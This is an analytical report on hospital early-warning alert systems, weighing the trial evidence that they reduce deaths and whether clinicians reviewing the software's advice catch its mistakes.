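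The trial enrolled 3,791 patients, but its planned analysis covered only those at higher risk of heart problems, and 798 remained after other exclusions. When nurses could see the readings, the median patient spent 71 minutes of the first 48 hours with oxygen saturation below 90%, compared with 104 minutes when they couldn't. Low blood pressure and fast heart rate did not differ significantly between the groups. Blood pressure had little room to improve, because the median patient in each group spent no time below the alert limit.

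| Outcome | Readings visible (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 4 | 7 |
| Moved to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
| Rapid response call | 33 | 44 |
| Given naloxone, which reverses opioids | 37 | 55 |
| Given new oxygen therapy | 224 | 214 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial was far too small to establish or rule out an effect on deaths. At these death rates, it would have needed about 3,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

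Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether half an hour less of low oxygen over two days matters to a patient. They also had to guess how nurses achieved this reduction, because about the same share of patients received oxygen in both groups. Nurses may have woken patients, moved them to open their airway, or encouraged them to breathe deeply, all of which are quick and may go unrecorded.

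The statistical model adjusted for whether patients died or moved to intensive care, although better monitoring might change both. Adjusting for a result of the treatment can hide or exaggerate the treatment's effect. The hospital also already used continuous monitoring routinely, so its nurses had experience with the alerts that nurses elsewhere would lack.

Khanna and colleagues compare their result with a Danish trial of 400 patients, in which continuous monitoring reduced the time with oxygen saturation below 88% by an average of 47 minutes a day. They suggest that the Danish system did better because it used AI and showed the results on mobile devices. They may be right, but the comparison is weak. The Danish figure is a mean, which a few patients with very long episodes can raise, whereas the American figures are medians. The two trials also used different limits and different patients.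 To find out what the AI added, researchers would have to give both groups the same sensors but only one group the AI.

One answer to the shortage of evidence would be a larger trial across several hospitals, but one such attempt ran into the pandemic.

*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports the SHEPHERD trial, in which wireless sensors alerted ward nurses when a patient's vital signs moved away from their usual level. The nurse then worked out a full early warning score. The researchers stopped at 57% of the planned number of patients because of COVID-19 restrictions, and all 230 patients with sensors came from one hospital. Three months after surgery, 39.1% of the patients with sensors had a new disability, compared with 43.7% of the 517 who had ordinary monitoring. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance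 in groups this small, and the researchers presented the figures only as a description.

*Impact of wearable wireless continuous vital sign monitoring in abdominal surgical patients*, a before-and-after study of 908 patients, had a weaker design but a clearer result. The median hospital stay fell from 5.5 to 5.0 days after a ward introduced a patch that measured heart and breathing rates every five minutes. Nurses also began to review each patient's trends on every shift, so the patch may not explain the whole reduction. The study ran from October 2019 to June 2022, and hospitals had other reasons to send people home early during the pandemic.

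Some hospitals try continuous monitoring and then drop it, as UC Davis Health in California did after piloting the BioButton, a small sensor that patients wear on the chest. Nurses who have used such a device can judge whether they learned anything new from its alerts, and the hospital can judge whether it was worth the money. But a pilot usually includes too few deaths and emergencies to show whether patients were safer with it.

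### Randomised trials of alerts

Few researchers have randomised patients to the arrangement that RWJBarnabas uses, in which software alerts the rapid response team directly. Kollef and colleagues did so in a trial published in 2014. According to Escobar and colleagues, patients in that trial whose alerts reached clinicians went home sooner, but no fewer died or went to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser Permanente study, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

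Sepsis alerts have had a larger test. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the plan for SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial on 45 wards. The software ran on every ward from the start, but its alerts were hidden from staff at first. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more randomly chosen wards. They could then compare these wards with those still waiting, to separate the effect of the alerts from general change over time. Once alerts were visible on a ward, a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge each one.

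The alert used qSOFA, a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. In 2024, Arabi and colleagues published results for about 60,000 patients. With the alerts on, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (relative risk 0.85, margin of error 0.77 to 0.93). Staff also ordered more lactate tests and intravenous fluids after an alert. However, new dialysis, *Clostridioides difficile* (a bowel infection linked to antibiotics) and emergency calls for cardiac arrest also increased. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, some wards took COVID-19 patients during the trial, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. Still, qSOFA had about the same relative effect on deaths as Kaiser Permanente's trained model, though it is simple enough for a nurse to work out mentally.

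An AI system that reads electrocardiograms has also reduced deaths in a randomised trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) covers 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. The software used each patient's electrocardiogram to estimate their risk of dying and warned the doctor if it was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Among patients with a high-risk electrocardiogram, the figures were 16% and 23%. The trial supports alerts from a trained model, but not continuous monitoring, because the software assessed a test that somebody had already ordered.

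Even accurate alerts can fail to help patients. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial of 6,030 patients whose blood tests showed a sudden loss of kidney function. For half of them, the software alerted the doctor. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% without alerts. The software was detecting injury that had already happened, so false predictions can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that doctors have few treatments for kidney injury beyond those they would give anyway.

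At the two non-teaching hospitals in that trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. Only 765 patients were treated there, and comparing several subgroups will sometimes produce an alarming difference by chance. But there is no good reason to dismiss the result, because a doctor who learns about a kidney injury may stop a useful drug or give fluids to someone whose heart can't cope with them.

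### Remote nurses or straight to the team

Kaiser Permanente and RWJBarnabas both report fewer deaths. Remote nurses screen the alerts at Kaiser Permanente, while the software at RWJBarnabas alerts the rapid response team directly. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced its results when NEJM AI published them in July 2026.

| | Kaiser Permanente | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|
| First to see the alert | Remote nurse | Rapid response team |
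| Hospitals | 19, starting at different times | 11, before and after |
| Patients compared | 43,949 stays that reached the alert threshold | 23,132 high-risk patients |
| Deaths without the programme | 20.4% within 30 days of the alert | 23.1% in hospital |
| Deaths with the programme | 15.8% | 18.6% |
| Adjusted result | Relative risk 0.84 | Odds 18% lower |
| Intensive care | Fewer admissions | No significant change |

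After adjustment, the two results are almost the same. At a death rate of 23.1%, an 18% fall in the odds corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.86. This similarity is not enough to conclude that the remote nurses make no difference and that Kaiser Permanente could save their salaries.

The studies don't support that conclusion, because each compared its own programme with no programme, and neither compared screened alerts with unscreened ones. The hospitals also had different software, thresholds and patients. Screening might have prevented some deaths at Kaiser Permanente by sparing the team false alarms, or caused some by delaying help, and the overall result could have been 0.84 in either case. To measure the effect of screening, a hospital group would have to send the same alerts through a nurse at some randomly chosen hospitals and directly to the team at others.

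Each study also has its own problems. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were and for changes over time, and deaths after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals. They estimate that the programme prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, close to the four per 1,000 in the CONCERN trial. But practical considerations determined the order in which hospitals started, except for the first three. Kaiser Permanente also gave each hospital rapid response nurses who were on duty around the clock and had no patients of their own, and such nurses might save lives even without the software.

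The researchers looked for how the programme could have worked but did not find an explanation. Vital-sign checks, treatments and resuscitation instructions hardly differed between the two groups. The only notable change was that fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. Escobar and colleagues say they can't rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture as the real cause.

The RWJBarnabas study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over time are more likely to have affected its result. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group was still finishing the installation of its Epic record system while it tested the index, and changes in record-keeping can affect which patients count as high-risk. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died, the death rate would be 23.1%. If better records raised another 242 patients above the threshold and they all survived,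 the rate would fall to 18.6% even though the same number of patients died. The study's risk adjustment should have removed some of this effect, but it relies on the same records.

The number of team visits is another reason for caution. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, or 12.2 more per 100, while the adjusted result implies about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100. If the extra visits caused the whole fall in deaths, roughly one in four of them saved a life, which would be a remarkable success rate, especially as transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. It seems more likely that earlier visits and other changes both helped. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rates the evidence as level 2, or "good", which seems generous for a study without a simultaneous comparison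 group.

Deaths can fall after hospitals introduce automated alerts partly because they were already falling. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital trusts, three of which had introduced digital sepsis screening tools. The odds of death were 5 to 12% lower after the tools were introduced, but once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall remained significant at only two of the three trusts. Escobar and colleagues mention a similar result from 292 Australian hospitals, where deaths were already falling before rapid response teams were introduced and mostly continued to fall as before.

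### Patients on either side of the threshold

A hospital that already uses alerts can still test them fairly by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the hospital sends an alert at a score of 60. A patient who reaches 61 is probably only slightly sicker than one who reaches 59, but staff receive an alert only for the first. If outcomes suddenly improve at 60, the alert is the likely reason.

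*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covered 9,938 patients at Stanford in 2021 and 2022. The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, which The Hospitalist describes as the most common system of its kind. Patients just above the index's alert threshold had a 10.4 percentage point lower risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest than patients just below it.

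This is better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, but the outcome is hard to interpret. Stanford counted a fall in rapid response calls as a success, while RWJBarnabas wanted more of them. Stanford's alert brought the patient's nurses and doctors together to discuss what to do. They might have treated the patient early enough to prevent an emergency, or they might have had no need to call the rapid response team because they were already there. Either would improve the combined outcome, which did not include deaths, but only early treatment would help the patient. The method also provides little evidence about patients far above the threshold, who are in the most danger.

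Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, calculated alerts for two groups of patients but sent them for only one. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes this study of 2,740 patients in four units. Because the software scored everyone, the researchers could compare patients who would have triggered the same alert. However, they did not assign patients at random, so differences between the units could have influenced the results, and the study's design cannot fully support the headline.

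### Fewer deaths with a less accurate score

The RWJBarnabas result does not contradict the Yale comparison, in which Edelson and colleagues found the Epic index less accurate than NEWS. Accuracy studies measure only whether alerts are right, but an alert saves a patient only if staff also act on it in time and their action changes what happens.

In an invented example, 100 patients are deteriorating. NEWS flags 52 of them, but nurses have grown used to its alerts and respond promptly to one in five, or about 10 patients. The Epic index flags 40, and the hospital sends those alerts to a team that responds promptly to four in five, or 32 patients. If a prompt response saves one patient in ten, the Epic index saves about three lives and NEWS about one, even though the index is less accurate.

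Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of NEWS. According to Escobar and colleagues' summary, deaths and intensive care admissions did not change, the number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. RWJBarnabas hospitals, by contrast, trained staff, adjusted the alerts over several years and sent them to people whose job was to respond. One of the RWJBarnabas study's senior authors told Rutgers Health that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

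Accuracy still matters. If the team in the example responded just as well to NEWS, it would reach about 42 patients instead of 32 and save four lives instead of three. RWJBarnabas compared the index with its own earlier care rather than with another score, so its result doesn't support choosing the index over NEWS or eCART. A better score may help most in hospitals with a good response team, and would help very little where staff ignore alerts.

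Training could also help patients who never trigger an alert. At Kaiser Permanente, intensive care admissions fell by 6% among patients who stayed below the alert threshold, although their death rate did not change significantly. The alerts can't have directly caused the fall in admissions. Staff may have become better at looking after all their patients, or the hospitals may have been admitting fewer people to intensive care for some unrelated reason.

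## Can human reviewers catch the system's mistakes, including obvious ones?

Hospitals often promise that a person will check the software's output before it affects the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that this assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which they aren't always. The easiest test of a reviewer is an obvious mistake, one that a competent clinician who can see the patient would reject at once. If reviewers miss some of those, they will probably miss more of the subtle ones.

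### Three kinds of obvious mistake

The simplest kind of mistake is a false reading, such as when a slipped cuff shows alarmingly low blood pressure in a patient who is sitting up and eating breakfast. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) reports nurses' complaints about systems that flag a bowel movement as an emergency. Anyone in the room can dismiss an alert like that, but someone still has to go there to check.

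A correct alert can also lead to the wrong treatment. For example, a hospital's standard response to a sepsis alert may be a large dose of fluid, which can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys don't work. To catch this mistake, the reviewer has to check whether the treatment is safe for the patient as well as whether the alert is correct.

The software can also fail to flag a patient who is visibly ill. People who review alerts never see this mistake, because there is no alert to review. The Kaiser Permanente model has a sensitivity of 49%, so it misses about half of deteriorations, and even a perfect reviewer of its alerts could not catch them. Some of those patients must look ill to anyone at the bedside.

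Missed alerts can be predictable, as with the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried and dropped. Nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit heard that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, a particular danger for their patients. The sensor measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in this kind of stroke, Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American. It didn't measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient. A nurse may notice slurred speech within seconds of greeting a patient, but may miss it if they only visit in response to the sensor's alerts.

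People can also become less watchful when a system gives no alert. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) illustrates the second form with an imaginary newly qualified nurse who puts off reporting a patient's slight decline because the system has not flagged it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same effect in an experiment, where participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. Most of those errors were serious, and some were potentially lethal.

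In that experiment, correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. If all errors mattered equally and both effects stayed the same at any level of accuracy, the software would have to be right at least 60% of the time to do more good than harm. A ward nurse may depend less on software than someone filling in a prescription on a screen, because she has the patient in front of her, but she loses that advantage if the hospital uses the software to justify sending her into the room less often.

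### A sepsis flag and a dialysis patient

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in his hospital's emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift's other nurses, told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

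When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear much fluid, and he warned that a large dose might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the sepsis alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and stepped in. According to Scientific American, the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. In Perrone's earlier account, the woman received a slow infusion of fluids instead. In both accounts, she did not get the large, fast dose.

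The alert may well have been correct, since low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis. The mistake was to give every flagged patient the same treatment. Hart saw the problem at once and told the charge nurse, but she apparently took the alert as a reason to overrule him. His objection was about whether the patient could tolerate fluids, which a sepsis alert does not indicate.

Her decision had some basis, since sepsis can kill quickly and hospitals write protocols partly so that staff don't lose time arguing over each patient. But when a protocol starts automatically, whoever objects has to stop it. Hart had to refuse a direct order, and the outcome depended on a doctor happening to be within earshot.

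This is one nurse's account of one patient, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. Nobody can know how the woman would have fared with the full dose. The case can't show how often such things happen, but it shows that hospital staff can be good at noticing mistakes and still be unable to stop them.

Reviewers who object can also face discipline, extra work or blame. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be harmless after an AI tool has marked it as suspicious. Ordering a biopsy that the patient probably doesn't need is easier than overruling the tool, because a doctor who overrules it has to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient and accept the blame if the tool turns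 out to be right.

Once a hospital knows about a mistake like the one Hart caught, it can change the protocol. The alert could check the record for dialysis and display an instruction to ask a doctor before giving fluids. Reviewers are most valuable for exceptions that nobody has thought of yet, but in those cases they have no written rule to support their judgment.

### The Imperial College simulation

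*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors stop dangerous advice. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care physicians took turns in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials.

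In each trial, the physician examined the patient and chose a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour. A screen then showed another pair of doses, which the physician believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves, and 76 of the 228 were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of one or both treatments. One was to greatly increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The physician could change the original doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if it were about to reach the patient automatically.

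The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (margin of error 75 to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21 to 37%). They would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, even though a panel of specialists had considered them plainly inappropriate.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, which also counts physicians who did not reject an unsafe recommendation but asked for senior help. Festor and colleagues think a senior doctor would most likely have rejected it, which seems plausible, but the experiment did not test this. The physicians wanted help with 40% of patients before seeing any recommendation and 57% after seeing an unsafe one, so some of these requests may have had little to do with spotting a mistake.

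Physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for help more often than their seniors (70% against 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, though chance could explain the difference. A junior doctor may therefore be a fairly safe reviewer during the day but less safe at 3 am, if the senior doctor is at home and the junior is reluctant to call.

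In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse then followed a script, trying up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave up their objection and accepted the unsafe treatment. Unlike the supervisor who pressured Hart, the nurse had no authority over them. The researchers suspect that a short briefing on the points the nurse raised could have prevented this.

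The screen also explained each recommendation in four ways, for example by listing the patient data that had influenced it most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked more at the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe, but not noticeably more at the explanations. They also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. The group was too small to rule out a modest difference, but it looks as though most physicians simply compared the recommendation with the dose they had just chosen.

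That would make the order important. A physician who has already decided on a small dose will notice a huge one, but a physician who sees the huge dose first has the harder task of noticing that something is missing from their own thinking. The simulation can't confirm this, because every physician in it chose a dose first.

Real reviewers may do worse than these physicians for other reasons. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made unsafe advice too easy to recognise. The physicians were under no time pressure and had no other patients to care for. They knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients, and a third of its recommendations were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, they had only a mannequin to examine and couldn't try a small change in dose and watch the response, as they could with a real patient.

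### What review gains and costs

A reviewer works rather like another alarm, this one for bad advice. In the simulation, reviewers detected bad advice with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 71%. The value of their review therefore depends on how often the advice is bad, just as the value of a deterioration alert depends on how many patients are deteriorating. This table applies the Imperial rates to 1,000 recommendations.

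| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, let through | Safe, stopped | Safe ones stopped for each unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 287 | 35 |
| 10% | 83 | 17 | 261 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 166 | 34 | 232 | 1.4 |

Reviewing every recommendation becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If 20% of the recommendations are unsafe, review is clearly worthwhile, though a hospital would do better to switch such a system off. If only 1% are unsafe, the reviewer stops 295 recommendations, of which eight are actually unsafe. Review then does more good than harm only if an unsafe treatment is at least 35 times as harmful as stopping a safe one.

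The harm from stopping a safe recommendation depends on what the patient receives instead. In the simulation, the physician already had another dose in mind, which the patient would presumably have received. The physicians' own choices varied widely, and their fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 millilitres an hour. Stopping a safe recommendation may therefore often have replaced one acceptable treatment with another, even though the researchers had told the physicians to distinguish a dangerous dose from one they merely disagreed with. Nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis, so a few of the "safe" recommendations may have deserved to be stopped.

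Stopping the system does more harm if nobody acts in its place. When a nurse dismisses a correct alert about internal bleeding, the hospital misses bleeding that the system had detected. When a doctor pauses a device that was about to raise a patient's oxygen flow, somebody has to raise it by hand, and the patient waits if everyone is busy.

Suppose the software's advice is unsafe 1% of the time and every unsafe treatment that gets through causes serious harm. If wrongly stopping a recommendation causes serious harm one time in 100, review prevents about eight cases of serious harm and causes about three. If the rate is one in 20, review causes about 14 cases, and patients would be safer without review. A hospital could estimate this rate by following up the patients whose recommendations its staff had stopped.

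These calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way however often the software is wrong, which is doubtful. A doctor who sees bad advice in every third case has good reason to be suspicious of the rest. One who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row will probably stop fewer safe ones, but may also approve the unsafe one when it comes. When mistakes are rare, the true figures in both "stopped" columns could therefore be lower than the table shows.

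### When reviewers trust the software

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that deliberately built up radiologists' trust in AI before giving them wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

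| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. This is much worse than the Imperial result, and several differences could explain it. A wrong mammogram category may look only slightly wrong, whereas the Imperial doses were extreme. The Imperial physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Neither experiment shows how often a bedside nurse would accept a plainly false alert, but together they suggest that a clinician's check could provide anything from fairly good protection to very little.

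In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training helps physicians catch an AI's mistakes. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted them. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

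Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. These figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If scores in the other three cases were unaffected, the physicians lost about 28 points in the cases with errors.

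The 14-point difference may reflect the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than a special trust in machines. A physician who relied on a misprinted textbook would also do worse, and few people would blame a bias towards textbooks. The comparison group in the trial received correct recommendations rather than none, so the difference also includes any help those recommendations gave. To isolate automation bias, researchers would need one group with no advice and another given the same errors by a human colleague.

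The result is worrying on either reading for a hospital that relies on reviewers, because trained physicians still adopted some of the errors. Which reading is right matters more for choosing a remedy. A warning about machines might help if people trust machines too much, but if wrong information from any source misleads them, they need a separate source of correct information, such as the patient.

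The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies at once. All 72 physicians had been trained in AI and could consult AI recommendations for six cases, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

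The score and the traffic light came from three other language models that had rated the recommendation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the added models rather than from physicians becoming better at spotting errors, because physicians could have done better just by distrusting anything with a red light. That would still help patients, but it would help less on a ward if the checking model used the same record as the model it checked. If a slipped cuff has put a false blood pressure into the record, both models will receive it.

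The Qazi trials and the mammogram experiment tested diagnosis, in which the reviewer has a case to think about and a fixed amount of time. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to monitoring. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses looked at vital signs, laboratory results and other data for ten patients on a screen and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were about each one. Some also saw the software's estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, some saw notes that marked the relevant data, and some saw both.

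Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%, but performance got worse by more than 100% when the software was most wrong. Participants rated their concern rather than giving right or wrong answers, so the 100% figure doesn't mean everybody was wrong. The notes made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

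Nearly all the participants were students, and none had a real patient to look at. Their situation was closer to a remote nurse's, who has only the record, than to a bedside nurse's. A specially trained remote nurse may well do better than a student, but she also sees the alert first, because it is why she opens the record.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results such as better accuracy, faster work or satisfied users. Most of the studies concerned diagnosis, and few measured what happened to patients. Software can improve the average result and still mislead people badly when it is wrong, as it did in the prescribing and nursing experiments.

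Some doctors go further. An essay in JAMA from August 2026, described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. The table of 1,000 recommendations shows how that could happen, since when advice is very good, most of what a reviewer stops is right. But the argument depends on the software being consistently better, and the essay's examples include simulated examinations and difficult diagnoses. On the wards, the Rothman Index only matched the interns, and Morey and colleagues found that neither the nurses nor the software was better in every case. A reviewer can still add something if the hospital arranges the review so that the reviewer's judgement doesn't merely repeat the software's.

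### How to arrange the review

One way to keep the reviewer's judgement separate from the system's is to ask for it first, as the Imperial researchers did. Their physicians took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient to do the examination and make both decisions. At Kaiser Permanente's rate of one new alert a day for every 35 patients, a hospital with 250 ward patients would have about seven alerts a day, which would take less than 40 minutes to review. In intensive care, reviewing 83 alarms per patient per day would take seven and a half hours for each patient. Independent assessment is therefore realistic for rare alerts and recommendations, but not for ordinary alarms.

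It's also hard to hide an alert from the nurse who has to answer it, because she knows the software has flagged any patient whose record it sends her. The hospital could mix in records of unflagged patients without telling her which are which, and show her the software's score only after she has given her own opinion. Reviewing one unflagged record for every flagged one would double her work, but she would occasionally find a patient the software had missed.

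#### A dedicated screening nurse

Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses can read the whole record, and they can recognise a false reading if the values before and after it are normal. They may also find a note about dialysis. But they can't see that a patient has gone pale, and they never review patients the software doesn't flag.

In the invented hospital from the earlier comparison, the software catches 14 patients and raises 150 false alarms per 1,000 patient-days, while current practice catches 10 patients with 60 false calls. If such a nurse dismissed 100 of the false alarms and one of the true alerts, the hospital would catch 13 patients with 50 false calls. That is better than current practice on both counts, so nobody would have to decide how many false calls a catch is worth. But if she dismissed four of the true alerts, the hospital would catch 10 patients, the same number as current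 practice.

At 5.4 minutes each, her 164 reviews would take about 15 hours, or just under four hours a day in a hospital with 250 ward patients. Alerts come at all hours, so the hospital would need somebody on duty day and night for four hours' work. Several hospitals could share one nurse, but two alerts would sometimes arrive together and one patient would have to wait.

Bedside staff still have to check alerts that a central team has screened. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from the central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess the patient every time, which takes them away from others already known to be at high risk. Half is only his estimate, and he may count an alert as true whenever the patient needed attention.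 If the estimate is roughly right, these alerts are much more reliable than the unscreened alerts from the six scores at Yale, of which at most 17% were right.

Each human step also delays the response. *Evaluation of Automated Alert and Activation of Medical Emergency Team* studied head and neck cancer patients at a hospital in northern India. A nurse there who found abnormal vital signs used to tell a junior doctor, who examined the patient and then called the emergency team. Once software called the team automatically, the time between deterioration and the call fell considerably. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* found the same on general wards, along with fewer deaths among the patients the team treated. The drop in deaths is weaker evidence, because the team may also have begun to see less seriously ill patients.

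A delay matters less the earlier the alert comes. At the higher thresholds in the Yale comparison, eCART gave a median warning of 11 hours, so ten minutes of review would hardly matter. The Epic index gave an hour or less, so ten minutes would take up a sizeable part of the warning. A hospital could also send the team at once while the nurse reads the record and calls the team back if the alert is plainly false. This would avoid delaying care, but the team would get less of the rest that screening was meant to provide.

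#### A second person

Requiring two people to check each recommendation may improve safety, depending on what happens when they disagree. This table assumes that 10 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, that both reviewers perform like the Imperial physicians, and that they make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Unsafe, stopped (of 10) | Safe, stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.3 | 287 |
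| Two reviewers, either can stop it | 9.7 | 491 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to stop it | 6.9 | 83 |

If either of two reviewers can stop a treatment, hardly any unsafe recommendations get through, but half of the safe ones are blocked too. If both must agree to stop it, most of the safe recommendations get through, but so do more dangerous ones than with a single reviewer. Letting either reviewer stop the treatment works well when it could kill the patient and can wait. Requiring both to agree makes sense only if a delay is nearly as dangerous as the wrong treatment.

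The assumption that the two reviewers judge independently is optimistic, because both see the same screen and the second often knows what the first thinks. A junior nurse who hears that the charge nurse has approved a treatment will probably examine it less carefully than if nobody had. The second reviewer should therefore decide before hearing the first one's opinion, and either should be able to call a doctor without the other's consent. In Hart's case, one of the reviewers would then have phoned a doctor, with no need for an argument or a lucky interruption.

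Requiring a second person to check a treatment adds a delay while staff find that person, which at night may take longer than the check itself. Hospitals could require the second check only for a few dangerous treatments. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* repeats a recommendation to use independent second checks only for high-risk decisions.

The same review recommends that clinicians give a reason whenever they override the software. Limongi objects to compulsory justifications because they make it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. He would let a nurse record her disagreement with one click and move on to the patient who worries her more, and he would later use the pattern of disagreements to correct the software. His approach seems better for alerts. A written reason helps anyone who investigates later, but a nurse can add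 it after she has seen her patients.

#### Checking afterwards

A hospital can also let the software act and have reviewers check a sample of cases later. This causes no delay but can't help the patients in the sample, so it suits errors that are minor or quickly reversible. It's also the only one of these arrangements that can easily include patients who triggered no alert.

Reviewing a random sample of records is an inefficient way to find obvious mistakes. If the software overlooks one visibly ill patient in every 1,000 patient-days, a reviewer who reads 20 unflagged records a day will find one about every 50 days. It would be quicker to start with patients who had no alert but died, went to intensive care unexpectedly or needed the rapid response team. The hypothetical system misses six deteriorating patients per 1,000 patient-days, which is one or two a day in a hospital with 250 ward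 patients. A doctor could read all of those records and ask the nurses what they had noticed and when. If the nurses had been worried for hours before the patient collapsed, the hospital would know that the signs were visible, and that either the software had no way to receive them or somebody had waited for an alert.

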